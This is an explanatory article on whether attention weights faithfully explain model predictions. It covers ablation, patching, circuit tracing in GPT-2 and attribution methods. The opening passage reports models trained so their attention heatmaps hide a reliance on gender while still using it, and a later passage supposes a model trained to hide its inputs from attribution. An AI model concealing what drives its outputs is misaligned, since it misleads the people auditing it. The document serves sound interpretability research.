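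Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that simpler models get around the penalty. A BiLSTM can copy information from the gender words to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention on gender words to zero in a trained BiLSTM model, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. In the same test, accuracy fell to about 50% for a model that did not mix information between words before the attention layer. That model had instead learned vectors with much larger norms for the gender words, which made up for their small attention weights.

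They also showed three graduate students heatmaps from BiLSTMs that predicted occupation partly from gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with the penalized model. They rated the penalized model's highlighted words almost as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Three people are a small sample, but the penalized heatmaps look convincing because they still highlight relevant words such as "medicine" and leave out only the gender words.

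### How much applies to transformers?

Apart from the BERT experiments, this evidence comes from classifiers in which one attention layer feeds the prediction. Serrano and Smith warn that models with many heads and layers may behave differently. A language model also scores every token in its vocabulary, so a change in attention that would not change a classifier's yes-or-no decision could still change a language model's output.

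The mixing problem does apply to transformers, because earlier attention layers mix information across tokens as a recurrent encoder does. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's finding that raw attention weights in their transformer tracked word importance in the first layer but not in the third.

### Weights that leave the output exactly the same

In a transformer, some changes to the weights make no difference at all to what a head writes. Suppose a head reads four tokens and its value vectors have only two entries:

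| Token | Value vector | Original weight | Alternative weight | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| C | (3, 3) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| D | (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Both sets of weights add up to 1 and produce the mixture (2.0, 2.2), but a heatmap would highlight C for one set and B for the other. The outputs match because the vectors for A and B have the same sum as those for C and D, so the head can move equal amounts of weight from C and D to A and B without changing the result. The change (+0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25) lies in a null space, the set of weight changes that leave the output the same.

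Brunner and colleagues proved that such changes must exist for long enough texts. With n positions and value vectors of d entries, an alternative set of weights must satisfy d equations to reproduce the output and one more to sum to 1. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions of change. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. In the example, n − d − 1 = 1. For a BERT head, where d = 64, the count is 63 at 128 tokens and 447 at 512. With a causal mask, n is the number of tokens up to the current position, so the count is lower for early rows than for late ones.

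Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. Both sets of weights in the table have the same effective attention, but it adds up to 0.93 rather than 1, and in other cases it can include negative numbers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction meant to avoid this problem. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlated with it less as texts grew longer. Effective attention also lacked the peak on [SEP] that ordinary attention has in the middle layers, which fits the finding that [SEP] usually has a short vector there.

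However, the head must be able to produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues left this condition out. If queries and keys have 64 entries, every row of the score table is a mixture of at most 64 basic rows, however long the text. This rules out many alternatives, so weights are unique more often than the original proof suggests, though not always. For a single row with the keys fixed, the head can vary only the 64 entries of its query and has 64 entries of output to reproduce, which usually leaves no room for small changes to the weights that keep the output the same.

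The proof concerns inferring the weights from the head's output. An analyst with access to the model can record the weights directly, and they determine how the output would respond to a change in a value vector. In the example, setting C's value vector to zero would remove (1.2, 1.2) from the output under the original weights but only (0.45, 0.45) under the alternative ones.

### Correct models with uninformative patterns

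Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied complete transformers that produce their own attention patterns, which avoids the objection about altered weights. Their models learned to continue strings of brackets. In a valid string, such as "[()]", each closing bracket matches the most recent open one, so "([)]" is invalid. The textbook method is to keep a stack of open brackets and check the top one, so an interpretable head would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

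A transformer can solve the task without such a head. Wen and colleagues analyzed two-layer models whose first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket. To predict perfectly on strings of any length, the second layer must let matched pairs cancel, because a completed pair does not affect what may come next. This places only a weak constraint on attention. For each matched pair, the difference between the two brackets' attention scores must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them.

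Equal attention to everything meets this condition. After "[()", the head gives a weight of 0.25 to the start marker and to each of the three brackets. If the value vector for ")" is the exact opposite of the one for "(", the two cancel, and the output contains only the start marker and "[". The MLP can then work out that "]" is allowed next. The same would hold if the head gave round brackets five times as much weight as square ones, since the round pair would still cancel. The value vectors and the MLP match the brackets, so the attention map doesn't show the matching.

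In practice, trained models with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't show the stack pattern. Adding a training term that encouraged the balance between matched brackets improved performance on longer strings, so the balance identified by the theory matters, even though it is hard to see in a heatmap. Wen and colleagues criticize interpreting one component alone, and note that their results don't conflict with work that traces a particular model's whole circuit.

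### What did each side establish?

The critics showed that a plausible heatmap need not be faithful. A model can depend on a word that gets almost no attention, and it can make the same decision without a word that gets a lot. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights aren't the one true account of a prediction. But they showed that learned weights contain information about which words are useful, and that finding other weights for one text doesn't make the original weights meaningless.

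Some of the disagreement remains because the two sides want to explain different things. Kadem and Zheng list three requirements for a faithful explanation: removing what it identifies as important should do harm, removing what it identifies as unimportant should not, and it should be the same for models that behave identically. Attention fails the third requirement in the bracket models. That is a serious failure if the aim is to explain which inputs determine the output. But the third requirement is the wrong test for an explanation of how a particular model computes its output, because that explanation should differ between models that work differently inside.

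The first requirement fails when a text contains several sentences that would each be enough on their own, as Kadem and Zheng also discuss. This is why Serrano and Smith's comparison between rankings is stronger evidence than the number of decisions that did not change after a removal.

### Learning which heads to trust

The early studies read importance directly from the size of a weight. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how to combine the weights of different heads so that the result predicts the effect of removing a source from the prompt. The simplest rule of this kind gives each head h a learned coefficient θ_h and scores source j as follows:

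score_j = Σ_h θ_h a_hj

Here a_hj is the attention that head h gives to source j. An ordinary average gives all heads the same coefficient, including those that mostly attend to a sink. A learned rule can give those heads a coefficient near zero and rely on heads whose attention tends to correlate with a real effect. This is compatible with the negative results, since a calibrated combination of many weights can be a good guide even when a single weight is a poor one. But the rule is calibrated by removing sources and observing the effect. It would need to be checked again on a different model or a very different kind of text, and it could fail on a model that was later trained to hide its inputs.

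*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that told a model not to use a certain word, and measured attention averaged over heads. Where most of the failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper concludes that attention at the point of decision doesn't separate the two outcomes. However, a few heads could have behaved quite differently in the two cases without changing these averages much.

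## What happens when an attention link is cut?

To find out whether a model uses an attention link, an analyst can change the link during a run and see how the output changes. There are several ways to do this, and they test different things:

| Intervention | What changes during the run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A head writes nothing | Whether the output depends on the head at all |
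| Mean ablation | A head writes its average output over many prompts | Whether the output depends on what the head writes for this prompt |
| Attention knockout | One position can't attend to another | Whether the model needs a direct link between them in those layers |
| Pattern patching | A head uses attention weights from another prompt but keeps its values | Whether it matters where the head reads |
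| Value patching | A head uses values from another prompt but keeps its weights | Whether it matters what the head finds there |
| Path patching | Only one later component receives the head's output from another prompt | Whether the head affects that component directly |

Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the prompt. They found zero ablation noisy and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. If the output encodes both that a name comes next and that the name is Mary, averaging over prompts with different names keeps the first piece of information and removes the second.

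The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice, but they averaged over sentences with three different names. An average over the sentences they studied would still have given later layers the information that a name occurs twice.

### Blocking before or after the softmax

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The method sets a chosen link's score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights proportionally so that they add up to 1, as happens when an analyst deletes a sink's column from an attention map and rescales the rest. Setting the link's weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged.

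In the "Rainy Paris streets" example, with the projected value vectors used earlier, cutting the link to "Paris" gives these results:

| Treatment of "Paris" | Weight on "Rainy" | Weight on "Paris" | Weight on "streets" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | (0.53, 0.40) |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Blocked before the softmax | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | (2.00, 1.33) |

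"Paris" contributed almost nothing, so zeroing its weight after the softmax barely changes the output. Blocking it before the softmax more than triples the length of the head's output vector, because the head then reads much more from the other two words. Geva and colleagues remark that Value Zeroing, which acts after the softmax, has effectively the same blocking effect as their knockout. This is approximately true when the blocked position has a small weight, but not when it is an attention sink, because blocking a sink greatly increases the other weights.

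Links can also be cut before or after the softmax in dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a model. *DropAttention* (2019) removes weights after the softmax and then rescales the rest to add up to 1, which is equivalent to blocking them beforehand. *Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021) blocks scores before the softmax and notes that if every score in a row is minus infinity, the positions get equal weights, so cutting all of a head's links this way doesn't turn it off.

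### Changing the pattern or the values

In experiments described earlier, Oh and Demberg changed only a head's attention patterns, imposing those from another prompt, while Tigges and colleagues froze the patterns and replaced only the value vectors. The choice of the other prompt determines what such a test can detect.

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the last position might attend to "Mary" and copy it. In a second prompt, "Mary" gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The two prompts are identical up to the second clause, so, with a causal mask, the value vectors in the first clause are identical too. Patching those values from the second prompt into the first would change nothing, but patching the attention pattern should make the head copy "John".

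If the second prompt is instead about Alice and Bob, with Bob giving the drink, the results should reverse. The attention pattern barely changes, because the head still attends to the first name, but patching the values makes the head copy "Alice".

### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used such sentences to trace a complete circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of the sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56. In outline, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. Heads at the last position use this information to change the queries of later heads, which then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

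The researchers found these heads in reverse order, starting from the prediction. Their main tool was path patching, which works as follows for a head h and a later component r:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original sentence again with h's output from the other version. Freeze every other head at its original output, so that h can reach r only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
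3. Record the input that r receives in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give r the recorded input, and let everything after r respond normally.

The change in the logit difference measures the effect of h through its direct path to r. Ordinary patching of h would instead change the input to every later component at once. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states that patching a component is equivalent to patching all its outgoing connections.

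Wang and colleagues first patched the direct paths from attention heads to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. From the last position, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggests that they copy the name. To check, the researchers calculated what the heads would write if they attended fully to a name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

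Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These heads also attend to "Mary", but their outputs lower its logit. An analyst who looked only at the attention maps would have put all five heads in one group. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues later explained in detail.

The name movers' maps don't show why they prefer "Mary" to "John". Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that influence this preference (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Without the information from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The paper calls these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Someone reading only their maps might wrongly conclude that the model is considering "John" as its answer, because from the last position they give the second "John"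 an average weight of 0.51.

They could steer the name movers either by the identity of the name to avoid or by its position. To separate the two, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference on the original ones:

| Names in the altered sentence | Positions unchanged | "Mary" and the first "John" trade positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
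| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Roles of the two names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the difference by 4.4 to 4.9, and reversing the identity signal lowers it by about 2. Position therefore matters more, and reversing its signal is enough to make the model prefer "John".

**Detecting the repetition.** The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so other heads must have already brought that information to the second "John". Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four main heads. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first and appear to detect duplicates.

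The other two are induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". From the attention maps and the usual behavior of induction heads, we would instead expect these two to raise the probability of "went" as the next word. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both pairs with outputs carrying the wrong position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but not the positions, the drop was less than 8% as large.

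The induction heads in turn depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token. The researchers found these heads by patching paths into the induction heads' keys. An attention map of a name mover shows one bright link, from "to" to "Mary", but the chain of heads that produced it runs mostly through "John" and "went".

### The role of "and"

Wang and colleagues didn't know exactly what the position signal was, but they expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions chosen from a large set. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise.

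The researchers decomposed the output of the attention layer containing one of the induction heads into features and removed them one at a time. Removing any of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated name that had previously come just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal in the example is something like "the repeated name is the one after 'and'".

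They tested this without the autoencoder, by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one test, the patches came from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions. These changes removed the names' identities, their absolute positions and the distance between the mentions, but preserved the order around "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs would leave 0%. In another test, which only changed "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%.

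So distance hardly matters, but the order around "and" matters a lot. Still, "and" can't explain the whole signal, since nearly half of the effect remained without it. The heads involved attend mainly to "John" and "went", so their attention maps barely show that "and" plays a role.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues ended up with a circuit of 26 heads, including several weaker versions of the types above and eight backup heads. When they replaced everything else in the attention layers with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLPs intact and didn't study them closely. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail.

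The circuit also led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so extra text alone wasn't the cause.

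"Interpretability in the Wild" does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Cutting a link can show what depends on it, but explaining why a head attends to a particular token requires studying the queries and keys, for example by steering the features that make them match.

### How models retrieve facts

The indirect-object task can be solved from the prompt alone, but completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" requires a fact stored in the model's weights. Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to study such facts in two older models, a version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts of this kind that it completed correctly.

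"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked the last position in a prompt from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words ("is owned by"), using a sliding window of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking a single layer would not have been enough, because the information could have crossed in an earlier layer.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The two effects occurred in the same order when the subject came later in the sentence. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation ("owned by") first and then use it to look up the answer at the subject.

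Before that lookup, the model adds information related to the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens that best match this vector are words associated with the subject. Disabling ten early MLPs at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling ten attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. An attention map can't show this step because it happens mostly in the MLPs.

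Attention then selects one item from this mixture. In 68.2% of prompts, the correct answer was the best-matching token for the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads don't simply copy the most prominent word at "Music". A strong attention link to "Music" shows where the lookup takes place but not which fact the heads retrieve.

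In a prompt like this, the subject includes the first token, which is often an attention sink, so blocking the subject might do harm by forcing attention that would have gone to the sink onto other tokens. But blocking only the subject's last token reduced the 68.2% to 37.7%, most of the way to the 30.2% reached by blocking the whole subject. This result counts against the sink as the main explanation.

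### Applications to newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated and extended this kind of study on 17 models. They disrupted each subject with random noise, then restored one component's normal output at the subject's last token to see whether the answer recovered. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs helped most, in line with the earlier work. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers helped more.

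But when Choe and colleagues started from a restored state and disrupted those attention layers again, the Qwen-based models hardly got worse. They concluded that this test had failed to suppress the attention layers. They then set attention outputs to zero in five consecutive layers at a time and again found that early attention mattered more than the MLPs in these models. The small effect in the first test could also mean that other components supply the same information. Zeroing attention in five early layers is also a drastic change, since every later layer depends on them. The main results come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the difference holds for larger ones.

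Researchers have also applied path patching to larger models. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. The prompts describe a person who turns left or right several times and sees an object after each turn. The model must name the object in view after the last turn. People do this perfectly, but the model was right only 48.7% of the time when it answered directly.

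Probes could read the direction and angle of each turn from the model's vectors with over 99% accuracy in most layers. The direction the person faced after a turn was harder to read, and accuracy declined in the later layers. Patching found a few important heads in the middle-to-late layers. Some appear to collect all the possible answer objects, and others appear to choose among them. Yang and colleagues conclude that these heads fail to connect the final direction with the right object.

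They then trained only those heads. The model improved at the task in half the computing time needed to train all its parameters, and it kept its general abilities. This shows that the heads are a good place to intervene, but it is weaker evidence for the account of what goes wrong, because training can improve a component regardless of what caused the original failure.

### Backup heads and self-repair

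Removing a head can make it look unimportant because other heads take over. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, they expected the circuit to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write "Mary" in their place, and head 10.7 even switched from suppressing the correct name to promoting it. They identified eight of the replacements as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like weak name movers, while the others did different things, such as attending equally to both names.

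One guess is that models compensate for removed parts because dropout trains them to cope with missing ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) is evidence against this as a full explanation, because it found later layers compensating for ablated ones in models trained without dropout. The compensation is usually incomplete. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a figure of about 70% from that study, which leaves about 30% of the original effect visible.

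Some of the repair involves no other head, because the model rescales the residual stream before applying the final matrix. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and a logit equals the first entry divided by the length, or 0.60. A head that added (1, 0) to the stream seems to account for 0.20 of this. Without that head, the stream is (2, 4), with length 4.47, so the logit is 0.45 rather than 0.40. The difference arises because what remains in the stream is divided by a smaller length.

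*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varies a lot between tokens. The paper also reports self-repair after ablating a head in the last layer of one small model. The attention heads and the MLP run in parallel in that layer, so only the rescaling could respond to the ablation.

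Path patching largely avoids this problem by freezing the other heads, so backup heads can't change their output while a head's direct effect is measured. Another remedy is to ablate a group of heads and then search again for heads that matter, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered the backups. They also removed various sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit were complete, performance should fall by about the same amount in both. Random sets passed this test, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The model therefore has alternative routes that the 26 heads don't include.

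### Redundancy

Redundancy can hide a component even when nothing changes to compensate for its loss. If two heads each supply enough information for the answer, removing either one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions. Noising puts values from an altered prompt into a normal run, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts values from a normal run into an altered one, to see what restores it. For a behaviour that depends on heads A and B, the results would be:

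| The behaviour needs | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks it | Doesn't restore it |
| Either A or B | Doesn't break it | Restores it |

An analyst who uses only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

Ablation and patching can also disagree about the same run, because ablation measures what a component contributes now, while patching measures how far that contribution could move. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 in favour of answer B, so that B leads by 1. Removing one head leaves B ahead by 0.5. But if the same head would add 1.5 in favour of answer A on another prompt, patching in that output puts A ahead by 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases every individual patch changes the decision and no individual ablation does.

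This helps explain some early results. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Michel and colleagues (2019) set BERT's 144 heads to zero one at a time and found that most contributed little on the tasks tested. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues (2019) gave each head a learned switch and penalized the model for keeping many switches on. Both studies found that models could lose most of their heads without a catastrophic drop in performance. This finding was useful for making models smaller, but it doesn't show that the removed heads did nothing in the full model, since the remaining heads may have compensated for their loss.

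Heads that look redundant on some text may differ on other text. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues took passages in which at least two consecutive tokens repeat and changed the earlier of them, so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. Head 5.1 needs a longer match, but both heads would do the same thing in a test with long repeated sequences.

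A head can also have several unrelated roles. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, mattered more than any other head in its layer for both copying digits and completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do more than one job. So if ablating a head has no effect on one task, we still know little about what it does elsewhere. Researchers can address this by testing many kinds of text, and can separate some of the roles by ablating single features instead of whole heads.

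### Unusual internal values

An intervention can also break a model by giving later layers values they never normally receive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that such damage reveals little about how the model performs the task. Mean ablation reduces the risk, and using values from a real run on a similar prompt usually reduces it further. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, patches between preferred and rejected answers by default and suggests zero ablation when no such pair is available.

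Patching from another prompt can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would find components that distinguish the two people. It would miss components that detect that the answer must be a country, because these do the same thing for both prompts. Finding all the parts of a circuit requires several contrasting prompts.

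The size of an effect also depends on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer differences between logits, which change more evenly but can also mislead. If a patch damages a model that gives a wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, the gap narrows as if the patch had restored something. Checking the two logits separately helps to distinguish damage from restoration.

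## Why does a head attend where it does?

Patching can identify the earlier components that direct a head's attention to "Mary", but it doesn't show what in the query matched what in the key. The attention score combines the query and key into a single number, so a score of 3.0 from "streets" to "Paris" could arise because streets belong to cities, because the head gives capitalised words high scores, or because several weaker matches add up. Researchers have developed ways to split such a score into interpretable parts.

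### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Written out in full, but without the factor √d and the rescaling of the stream, the attention score is:

s_ij = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

This expression is bilinear, which means that it splits into a sum, as in UNPACK, whenever x_i or x_j is a sum. A sparse autoencoder supplies such sums, because it approximates the residual stream at each position as:

x_i = Σ_m f_im u_m + b + e_i

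Here u_m is the direction of feature m, f_im is how active the feature is at position i, b is a constant bias, and e_i is the error, the part of the stream that the autoencoder misses. Substituting for both positions gives:

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_im f_jn (u_m W_Q W_Kᵀ u_nᵀ) + terms that include a bias or an error

The number in parentheses depends only on the head's weights. It measures how strongly the head matches feature m in a query with feature n in a key. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call the list of all these terms a QK attribution. They sort the terms by size and read the largest.

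A year earlier, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had used the same expansion on GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Their prompt contained "WebM" twice, and an induction head at the second "Web" attended to the first "M". The largest terms in the attention score paired a "Web" feature in the query with a "preceded by Web" feature in the key, as the two-head account of induction predicts.

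### What the division leaves out

A QK attribution explains the score at one position, but the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at the other positions too. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 3.0, with 2.0 from a match between "part of a city" and "city name", and 1.0 from a match between the query's bias and a feature that is active on every English word. The other two words have scores of 1.75 and 1.05, which include the same 1.0. Subtracting this 1.0 from all three scores leaves the weight on "Paris" at 0.70, so a third of its score has no effect on the attention weights. Removing the city match instead lowers the weight to 0.24.

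*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a preliminary step that helps with this problem. (A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder.) It splits each query into the head's mean query and a specific remainder, splits the keys in the same way, and so divides the score into four terms:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k̄ + q′ · k′

Within one row of an attention map, the first and third terms are the same for every source position, so the softmax cancels them. The second term raises the score of certain tokens whatever the query is, and the fourth depends on both the query and source tokens. The paper then broke the scores down by feature and found that only a few feature pairs mattered much. In one example, a single pair was far stronger than any other.

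Position also affects how strongly a head attends to a token. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The same two features then match more or less strongly depending on the distance between them, and nothing in the residual stream records this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the model's weights into components, rather than its activations into features. It accounts for distance by splitting the score among pairs of components separately for each head and each offset between positions. The pairs' contributions add up to the full score, so an analyst can select a few pairs and see which part of the pattern they produce.

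### From one head to a whole prediction

A large model has too many heads to examine them all, so Kamath and colleagues first find the ones that matter for a prediction. They build an attribution graph, a network whose nodes are features and whose links measure how much one feature contributes to another. Their team's earlier graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. For many prompts this left out the most important step, because the graph showed that the model copied an answer from some position but not how it picked that position.

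To connect the two parts, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to a link. For a feature s at the source and a feature t at the reading position, the head loading is:

L_h = a_h f_s f_t (u_s W_V W_O · u_t)

Here a_h is the head's attention weight between the two positions. A head with a high weight still gets a low loading if its OV circuit doesn't turn feature s into a vector that points along feature t.

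The method places features at every layer, so each link crosses only one attention layer. This avoids the huge number of paths that UNPACK has to prune. The drawback is that effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### "Aunt Sally"

The main tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", which a small set of heads copies from its first occurrence. These heads' largest QK terms suggest two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

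Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the chosen heads. The values stayed the same, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the heads attend to "Sally" partly because of these features. Neither the bright cell at "Sally" nor its disappearance under ordinary ablation could establish that.

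In an earlier step, the model has to identify "Sally" as an aunt's name. The heads that carry this information attend from the first "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Their scores came mainly from "first name" features in the query matching "title before a name" features in the key, whereas the textbook version of such a head attends to the previous token. The analysis left out positional effects, which probably matter too, because "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when a text mentions several people with titles.

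A variant of the prompt shows that a head can attend to a token for several independent reasons. When the first sentence contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. The query's bias also matches general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

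Sometimes the query matters more than the key. Given a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model predicts "grand" (large). Weakening "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads led the model to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

### Multiple-choice questions

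In another prompt, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier attribution graph linked the letter "B" in the list to the answer "B". The same is true of any correct answer to such a question, so the link doesn't show how the model chose.

The QK attributions showed that the relevant heads' queries match a "correct answer" feature in the keys. Part of the match comes from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this mechanism, Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on option B's tokens, in some cases also adding it to option A or C. They report that the experiments confirmed the mechanism.

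So the bright cell at option B results from the model's earlier evaluation of that option, at the option's own position. The researchers could trace that evaluation only partly. It seems to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question's wording, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Heads that check whether a statement fits

Asked to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes", and with "red" it says "No". One would expect it to recall the colour of bananas and then compare. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of heads read from "banana" at the position of the colour word:

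| Colour in the question | Effect on score in concordance heads | Effect on score in discordance heads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises it | Lowers it | Yes |
| Red | Lowers it | Raises it | No |

Concordance heads attend when the two words fit together, and their OV circuits then write a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend when the words clash, and write a feature for discordant statements. The link from the colour to "banana" looks the same in both kinds of attention map, so a bright cell alone doesn't show whether the words fit or clash.

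To test the account, the researchers took the "yellow" prompt and, in the queries of these heads, added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip an answer. Flipping "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than flipping "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. This may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but needs to fail only one to count as wrong.

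The same heads also responded to arithmetic. For "18+5=23", in the concordance heads, a query feature at "23" for numbers separated by steps of five matched the "5". For "18+6=23", the discordance heads attended to the "6". The researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum, though it may have done so, because their method can miss a computation hidden in the error terms. They say it remains to be seen how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

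### One function, many heads

Changing the model's answer to the "Aunt Sally" prompt required steering roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that self-repair made many of these necessary. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough. Even then, the function was spread across more than a handful of heads.

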